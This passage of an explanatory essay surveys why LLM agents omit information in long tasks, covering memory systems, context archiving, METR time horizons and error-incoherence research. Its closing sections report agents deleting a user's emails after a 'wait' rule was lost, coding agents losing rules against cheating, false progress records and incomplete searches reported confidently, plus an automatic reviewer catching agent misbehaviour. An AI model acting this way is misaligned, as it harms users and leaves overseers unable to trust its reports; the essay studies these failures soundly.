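Storing an answer outside the context window does not help if the model never returns it. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, which cost $1.12, Qwen3-Coder had the full list of pairs in a variable after its first step. It kept checking the list, repeated the whole classification five times, and finally wrote a different, incorrect answer from its own context window.

In another run, the model had to determine which of two categories was more common among 3,182 questions, and the prompt prohibited estimating. The model answered correctly, but the code printed in the paper counts at most 1,000 of the questions. Checking only the answer would not reveal this omission.

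Qwen3-Coder also tended to make thousands of sub-calls for simple tasks until the researchers added a warning to its prompt. It made more coding errors than GPT-5, and with deeper recursion the errors spread to the sub-calls. Its OOLONG score fell from 48.0 with one level of recursion to 32.0 with three. Qwen3-8B couldn't code well enough to use the system effectively, though training on 1,000 example runs improved its scores by a median of 28%.

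A typical run with GPT-5 cost less than giving the model the whole input, but a few runs in which the model struggled cost far more. With two levels of recursion, OOLONG questions cost an average of $1.10 each, with a standard deviation of $3.25. The researchers leave limits on these costs to future work.

### A puzzle that needs every clue

Searchable stores did badly in *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which asks models questions about the history of a guessing game. The player tries to identify a hidden Pokémon and can use a search tool that lists the Pokémon that fit given conditions. After each guess, the game reports which attributes are right and whether numbers such as total strength are too high or too low. A program generated the histories, which range from 32,000 to 4 million tokens. In one version, codes such as "Item_84" replace all the names, so a model can't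 rely on what it already knows about Pokémon.

The researchers gave Qwen3-30B either the full history or one of four memory systems: standard RAG, A-Mem, Mem0 or MemoryOS. MemoryOS was slightly ahead at 32,000 tokens, but at most other lengths the model did best with the full history. RAG's performance stayed steady as the history grew, but was much lower.

Fang and colleagues think this happened because the answer depends on every clue. If the clues are that the target is a Grass type, weighs less than 10 kg and can't fly, an agent that retrieves only the first two may be left with several candidates and no sign that a clue is missing. Each memory system returned five chunks, so if a question depended on eight rounds and each chunk covered one round, no search could have supplied them all. The tools also returned long structured lists, which software made for ordinary prose may split or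 summarise badly.

The experiment didn't test this explanation, which it could have done by returning 50 chunks, for instance. It used one fairly small model and the systems' default settings. The plain model's lead also means less on the longest histories, because the open models as a group scored close to zero by a million tokens.

Another result from the study does suggest that the amount of evidence matters. For each kind of question, the researchers calculated how many tokens a model must read to gather the evidence. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy with 128,000 tokens of history.

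| Search results in the history | Question about | Tokens needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Long lists, few rounds | The game's feedback | 536 | 68.2% |
| Short lists, many rounds | The game's feedback | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Short lists, many rounds | The search results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Long lists, few rounds | The search results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy falls as the amount of evidence grows, even though the total length stays the same. The questions also differ in other ways, so four averages aren't enough to establish the cause.

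Memory systems have also done poorly on more ordinary records. AMA-Bench consists of questions about 208 completed agent histories. Mem0 answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 57.5% for a plain keyword search, but used only a tenth as many tokens. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites MemoryAgentBench, where no memory design mastered all four of the abilities tested: retrieval, learning during the task, understanding over long stretches, and forgetting on request.

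### Keeping only the plan

If an agent can't keep everything, its plan seems worth saving. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tried saving the plan with Llama-3.1-70B in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating an egg and putting it on a table. They ran each method 150 times.

| What the model kept | Successful runs |
|---|---:|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| Instructions and the last four messages | 22.0% |
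| The same, plus the plan | 20.7% |
| The same as the second row, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

Saving the plan made no real difference (31 successful runs instead of 33). A plan might include finding an egg and heating it, but it doesn't record which cupboards the agent has already searched. Mehta and Datta conclude that scaffolds should preserve more of the task's state than the plan alone. They call this test descriptive because they no longer have the results for individual tasks. The test also used Llama-3.1-70B, which is an old model.

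To measure how much the plan affects the model's internal state, the main experiment replayed the same actions with and without the exchange in which the model wrote its plan. It then compared the two internal states just before the model's next action, using cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors), where 0 means they point the same way. The distance fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second.

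That could mean that the model soon stops using the plan, or that its actions and written thoughts already contain what it needs from the plan. Removing the exchange also shortens the history, which alone may change the numbers. In Qwen3, a reasoning model, the difference grew over time instead.

### Agents that archive their own context

In June 2026, Xu, Li and Zhang's *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* introduced VISTA, a system that lets agents decide what stays in the context window. VISTA divides the history into numbered blocks and, to help the model choose, shows it a dashboard with each block's size and age and the space that remains. The model can archive a block, which replaces it with a short summary and a file path. The exact text stays in the file, and the model can read all or part of it later. If the window overflows, VISTA disables the agent's other tools until the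 model has made room.

The dashboard shows a model the size of its own history, which models can't judge well from the text alone. Without it, four models misjudged that size by a median of 43% to 84%.

On LOCA-bench, the test of office tasks in a growing workplace, all methods used Gemini 3 Flash with a limit of 128,000 tokens. For BrowseComp-Plus, the researchers set the limit at about 12,000 tokens so that an ordinary agent would often lose the key document.

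| Method | LOCA-bench | BrowseComp-Plus | Tokens per LOCA-bench task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary agent | 22.7% | 39.3% | 3.51 million |
| Context folding | 34.7% | 43.3% | 3.41 million |
| Claude Code's scaffold | 42.7% | 52.0% | 6.72 million |
| Automatic archiving, with recovery | 44.0% | 45.3% | 2.73 million |
| VISTA | 50.7% | 58.0% | 2.86 million |
| VISTA without the dashboard | 37.3% | 50.0% | 5.25 million |
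| VISTA without recovery | 45.3% | 43.3% | 2.99 million |

VISTA solved 38 of the 75 office tasks at $0.93 per task, while the ordinary agent solved 17 at $1.26. VISTA solved only five more tasks than automatic archiving, a difference that could be due to chance. Folding's low score doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' results, because they had trained their model to fold.

The dashboard also led the model to archive less and read back more. Over the 75 tasks, the model archived blocks 69 times and read them back 105 times, compared with 255 and 57 times without the dashboard. Fan and colleagues had found that coding agents often ignored a tool for reopening old results, so models may need a visible list like this before they use an archive.

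Recovering archived material wasn't always the reason for success, however. Of the tasks that only VISTA's agent solved, it archived something in 16 and read the material back in 8 of those. In the other 8, freeing up space may have been enough. Even an exact archive can't restore what the agent never fetched. If the shop agent archives only the first 100 products, the file will contain nothing from the second page.

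### Whether the agent knows what it will need

Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on any method that keeps no outside copy. Suppose the history has $N$ blocks of $k$ random bits each, and the agent can keep only $B$ bits. Afterwards it learns which block it has to reproduce exactly. Its chance of success is at most

$$\frac{B}{Nk} + \frac{1}{k}$$

An agent that has to summarize 100 blocks of 1,000 random bits in 20,000 bits can reproduce a requested block at most 20.1% of the time. An agent with an archive can open the right file and succeed every time. Real messages aren't random, so a good summary does better than this limit. The proof also assumes the agent knows which file to open, while a real agent has to work that out.

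The limit applies because the agent does not identify the relevant block in time to copy it into its notes. If it did, a short note would be enough. Notes therefore suit information with an obvious later use, such as the lease deadline or a list of the messages already sorted.

An exact archive with a visible index is safer than a summary when the agent can't predict what information it will need but will recognise the need when it arises. For example, the user of an email agent might ask three weeks later what a plumber charged. A summary of the inbox would probably leave that out, but the agent can search the archive for it.

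A sub-agent or a folded branch works best when the main agent can specify in advance what result it needs, such as the cheapest flight on Tuesday. If the main agent later needs to know whether the fare included luggage, the report may not include that detail.

Some tasks clearly require nearly all of the input from the start. Counting complaints and listing pairs of users are examples, and they suit a recursive system because code can ensure that the model examines every piece. The guessing game is harder to divide because the clues identify the target only in combination. On that task, the full history worked better than the four memory systems, but Fang and colleagues didn't test a recursive system. These methods may not be worth the extra work for short inputs. VISTA and the ordinary agent performed about equally in workplaces of 8,000 tokens, and the recursive system consistently beat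 plain GPT-5 only beyond about 16,000 tokens.

A rule such as "don't delete anything until I confirm" should stay in the text that the scaffold gives the agent at every turn, because the agent has no reason to search for a rule that is no longer in its context.

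## Whether larger models and longer windows reduce omissions or move them to larger tasks

Newer models make fewer of the omissions that earlier tests recorded, but people also give them larger tasks, and the models often leave something out of those. The table lists the nine cases described so far.

| Case | What got lost | Where it showed | Newer or stronger models | Larger or harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
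| One fact among 20 documents | A fact in the middle | About 3,000 tokens; 22-point spread | About 2 points in English, on an easier test | Unclear; the 2026 repeat also used 20 documents |
| One of eight similar texts | The right text | 512,000 tokens or more; GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% | GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% | Counting nearly every line: best score 62.4 at 128,000 tokens, without Astra |
| Required words in a report | Almost a third of 500 words | Lists of a few hundred | All 500 included | DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped nearly half of 2,000; GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 |
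| Office tasks | Unread pages, unused e-mails | Workplace of 256,000 tokens; best score 21.3% | 65.3% with ordinary summaries | The same set-up scored 86.7% at half that size |
| Running total | The current total | About 15 turns | GPT-5 added 2,176 words in one turn | Errors return on longer lists |
| Vending business | Whether goods had arrived | 18 simulated days | Profits over a full, harder year | Bad deals now cost more than breakdowns |
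| Inbox rule | "Don't act until I tell you to" | One summary of about 100,000 tokens | GPT-5.4-mini kept 7% to 98% of such rules | Fewer rules survive in longer histories |
| Coding for hours | Rules against cheating | The first summary | Claude Opus 4.6 lost far fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex | More rules missing from later summaries |
| External memory | Text the agent never fetched | From about 32,000 tokens | Better scaffolds helped the same model | Fails when an answer needs more pieces than the search returns |

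The similar texts, word lists and office tasks come closest to a direct comparison, because newer models took much the same test as their predecessors, at more than one size. The newer models did better than their predecessors at the old size, but most still did worse as the test grew. The other rows compare different tests, or models of about the same age.

### Fewer omissions, larger tasks, different faults

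The best-supported claim is that omissions become rarer on a task of fixed size, but there are exceptions. Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly scored less than half what Opus 4.6 did on the similar texts, and GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 at counting because it refused so many questions.

There is also good evidence that omissions now begin on larger tasks than before. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on the word lists in 2025, missed only a few words out of 100 but 15% of 250. A year later, some models included nearly all the words even when the lists ran into the thousands.

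It is harder to say whether the kind of omission has changed, because the tests have changed too. The 2023 document test involved no summaries, so it could not have detected a rule lost in summarizing. Tests that stayed similar show some signs of change. On very long word lists, models began to refuse, or to use their whole output limit on reasoning, instead of just leaving words out.

Longer windows seem to have reduced omissions less than better models have, since they help only with text that the scaffold would otherwise have cut or summarised. In the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash was far from filling its million-token window, yet its score fell by almost three quarters as the workplace grew.

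### The argument that omissions only move

Even so, users may not see fewer omissions. If each new model makes fewer errors per item, people may trust it with more items, leaving the number of omissions in a typical task the same.

Suppose a model misses 1% of items. If it works through 50 items, it misses half an item on average and has about a 61% chance of missing nothing. Its successor misses only 0.1%, so the user gives it 500 items. It also misses half an item on average and also has about a 61% chance of missing nothing. With an omission rate of $q$ per item, $n$ items and independent errors, the chance of no omission is

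$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-qn}$$

so only the product $qn$ matters. Omissions per task fall if the error rate drops faster than tasks grow, and rise if it drops more slowly.

| Omission rate | Items in the task | Average omissions | Chance of none |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 50 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 150 | 0.15 | 86% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.1% | 1,500 | 1.5 | 22% |

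Even when the product stays level, the newer model omits fewer items overall. The older model would have needed ten tasks to get through 500 items and would have missed about five of them, while the newer model misses one. But to find that one, a reviewer has to search all 500 items instead of the 50 in one of the older model's tasks.

The calculation assumes the same error rate at every task size, but in tests the rate often rises with size. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 1.6 of 100 required words but about 155 of 500, almost a hundred times as many omissions for five times as many words, though perhaps partly for lack of space. At the lower rate, five separate reports with 100 required words each would have missed about eight words in total.

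Splitting a task can therefore help as much as using a better model, if the task can be divided. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a set of measurements from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, doesn't count searching ten million words for specific details as a long task, because many people or parallel model calls could share the work. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Such work is much harder to split without losing information.

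### Clustered errors and missed checks

The 61% figure is also calculated as if errors were independent, but real failures tend to cluster. METR found that, of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

How an error rate affects the user depends on whether the omissions are clustered. Suppose a model misses 10% of the items in one task out of ten and nothing in the other nine. It misses 1% of items on average, but if each task has 50 items, each bad one lacks about five. This is better than spreading the same omissions evenly if the user can tell which tasks went badly. Otherwise it may be worse, because nine complete results encourage the user to trust the tenth.

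An agent can also check its work. If a check finds 80% of the omissions, the 500-item task averages 0.1 omissions and has a 90% chance of none. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's measure, attributes the growth in the length of tasks models can complete mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. If models keep getting better at adapting to mistakes, omissions need not grow in proportion to task size.

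However, it may help less with omissions than with other faults. A bug makes a test fail, which gives the agent something to adapt to, but an overlooked message produces no error. In the experiment with clinical notes, models were also much worse at confirming that something was missing than that something was wrong. Catching 80% seems plausible when the agent can check its work against a list, but optimistic when it can only ask itself whether it forgot anything.

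### Whether people expand tasks to the limit

Many tasks, such as processing an inbox or filling in a tax return, don't grow when a better model comes out. If the per-item error rate on a 50-item task falls from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of a complete result rises from 61% to 95%. Expanding the task to 500 items would bring that chance back down to 61%, but users have no reason to do so.

Some figures for settings where tasks can grow come from OpenAI, which uses its own agents heavily. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

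These figures allow a rough test of the argument. If a researcher had given agents two-to-four-hour tasks in March and tasks twice as long in October, the agents' success rate would have risen from 23% to 35%. Tasks would have had to more than double in length to keep the failure rate constant.

The test is rough partly because it covers failures of every kind. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, also reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. The figures overstate the progress if staff learned to pick tasks that suit agents, and understate it if they moved on to harder ones. The choice of task matters, since agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models.

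People may also hand over more tasks rather than larger ones. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that agent working time per OpenAI researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, and that by mid-October more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once. Omissions per task can then fall while the total reaching each person rises. If agents made half as many omissions per hour but worked eleven times as many hours, each person would have more than five times as many omissions to find.

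### Task horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's measurements are the best-known evidence that models can do longer tasks. METR times human experts on software, machine-learning and security tasks, then has each model attempt each task, normally six times. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time humans take, and uses it to find the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. This length, called the time horizon, is measured in hours of human work, not in steps or the time the agent takes.

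In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes, meaning it was expected to complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. Its 80% horizon was 15 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

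In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doesn't take that last figure literally, although she works at METR. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has few very long tasks, and METR has only guessed how long many of them would take a human. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

The horizons support the claim that the task size at which models fail has grown, but they don't separate overlooked requirements from other failures, such as bugs and misunderstandings, so they can't be used to calculate an omission rate. The displacement argument is also partly true by definition, because a user who always chooses tasks at a model's 80% horizon will see one in five fail, however good the model is.

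Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

In November, METR published an update to its earlier work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on tasks that required judgement. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

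Ordinary work may be even harder. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than extrapolations of METR's chart, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's figure of 46% for tasks of two to four hours does seem inconsistent with a benchmark horizon of 12 hours. But staff choose those tasks, and if they choose harder ones over time, the horizon inside the company will seem to grow more slowly than the models improve.

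### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

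$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

In this model of task success, doubling a task's length squares the agent's success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, which is close to the prediction. The model suggests that a long task consists of many parts that the agent must all get right, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

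Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a parameter $k$ that lets the risk change:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

The risk is constant when $k = 1$ and falls as the task goes on when $k$ is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The table shows what these values imply for a 50% horizon of one hour.

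| | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant risk, $k = 1$ | 93% | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| AI agents, $k = 0.6$ | 84% | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Humans, $k = 0.37$ | 74% | 50% | 31% | 20% |

Agents therefore do better than the constant-risk model predicts on very long tasks and worse on short ones. The 99% horizon shrinks from 52 seconds to about 3 seconds.

A falling risk doesn't necessarily mean that agents get better at correcting themselves as they go, because METR's data compare tasks of different lengths, not the early and late minutes of one run. If a model always passes some tasks and always fails others, the easy ones will keep the average up at long durations, and the fitted risk will fall even if the agent never recovers from a mistake. Ord made a similar point about the human curve, which pools people of different ability. METR found that GPT-5 always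 passed some tasks and always failed others, which makes this explanation plausible for agents too.

The data also aren't enough to determine how reliable agents are on short tasks. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, but the two give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. A company that can tolerate one failure in a hundred therefore has no good estimate of how long a task it can give an agent.

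As models improved, $k$ hardly changed, and most of the progress came from a lower risk of failure throughout the task. If the risk is constant during a task, halving it means that tasks twice as long fail as often as the original tasks did. With $k = 0.6$, halving the risk at every point means that tasks about 3.2 times as long fail as often as the originals did. This is the displacement argument applied to failures in general, but it doesn't show whether users will assign tasks that much longer.

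### Random failures in longer tasks

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by doing things that serve no goal at all. They divide a model's error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs from run to run. Incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias} + \text{variance}}$$

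If an agent sorts the same inbox many times, its incoherence is 0 when it overlooks the landlord's letter every time and 1 when it overlooks a different message each time. The distinction is useful for choosing a remedy, because repeating the task recovers only messages that the agent sometimes catches. If each run has an independent 10% chance of missing a message, the combined list from three runs has a 0.1% chance of missing it.

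The experiments used models from summer 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. In a reply to critics, co-author Sohl-Dickstein calls the link between longer tasks and more incoherent errors "extremely robust". He says the link between incoherence and a model's intelligence is complex, and that more intelligent models are not consistently more coherent on fixed tasks.

Anthropic's post about the research says that total error falls as models grow. Incoherence can still rise, because it is the share of that error due to variance. If bias falls from 30 points to 2 and variance from 10 to 3, total error drops from 40 to 5, while incoherence rises from 25% to 60%. The second model is far more dependable despite its higher incoherence. The critical post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper and its publicity shift from this technical meaning of "incoherence"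 to the everyday one.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion. The main experiment groups benchmark questions by how much reasoning the models wrote and compares incoherence across the groups. Questions that need more reasoning probably differ in other ways too, so the length of the reasoning may not be what makes the errors random. The running-total test separates length from difficulty better, because it varied the number of steps while keeping them alike, but it didn't measure incoherence.

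If the link holds for agents, omissions in larger tasks will be less predictable. A developer who sees an agent read every message in ten trials will have less reason to expect it to do so in the eleventh, but comparing several runs would catch more omissions.

### An agent smaller than its surroundings

There is also a theoretical argument that no improvement will eliminate omissions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses agents that are part of the world they act in. Such an agent is smaller than its environment, so it can't hold a complete model of that environment. A complete model would also have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself.

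If the world can be in more states than an agent's memory can, at least two states of the world must leave the memory in the same state, and the agent can't tell them apart from memory alone. This is true of people and of any agent with finite memory, whether its context window holds a thousand tokens or a trillion.

But it proves only that an agent must select. Let $A(w)$ be the set of acceptable actions when the world is in state $w$. Confusing the states $w$ and $w'$ forces a mistake only if no action is acceptable in both:

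$$A(w) \cap A(w') = \varnothing$$

The argument implies that some states must look alike to the agent, but not that confusing them affects its task. An agent that can't tell two newsletters apart will still file both correctly, though mistaking the landlord's letter for a newsletter would be a problem. The agent can also look up what it doesn't remember in the archives described in the previous section.

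A reasonable selection can still be harmful later, as when the user asks what the plumber charged and the selection omitted it. The counting argument applies equally to models of all sizes, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens or whether it happens less with larger models.

### Omissions that could cause serious accidents

The inbox deletion is the most direct example of an omission causing an accident. The agent had a tool whose effects are hard to undo, the only rule against using it was in a chat message, and the task gave the agent a reason to use it. The coding agents that lost their rules against cheating probably had less reason to break them.

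Greater capability can make such accidents worse, because a strong agent that loses the rule can finish deleting the messages before anyone notices, while a weak one may get stuck after ten. The rules most at risk are still those that only the user could have supplied, such as "don't touch the old server, the payroll still runs on it".

An incomplete search that ends in a confident report is less dramatic and harder to detect. If an agent checked only the first 100 of 200 aircraft parts, as the shop agent did with its products, and found no defects, its report would look the same as one from a complete inspection. People will probably check such reports less often as agents become more reliable.

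False records of progress carry a similar risk, since later steps build on them. In the vending business, an agent's wrong belief about one delivery led to legal threats. If a hospital's agent recorded a test as done when it had only been ordered, that error alone could cause real harm. By contrast, a missing word in a report or a half-built feature is usually visible in the result, and somebody can fix it later.

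Models have become better at avoiding some of these accidents on fixed tests. OpenAI ran agents on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour and recorded failures in 22.0% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. When an automatic reviewer checked the agents' actions, the rates fell to 4.3% and 1.8%. The reviewer prevented about four fifths of Sol's failures but a quarter of Astra's, so the failures that remain in a better model may be those that are also hard for a reviewer to recognise. A reviewer working from the same summary as the agent would be no more likely than the agent to know that the user had said to wait.
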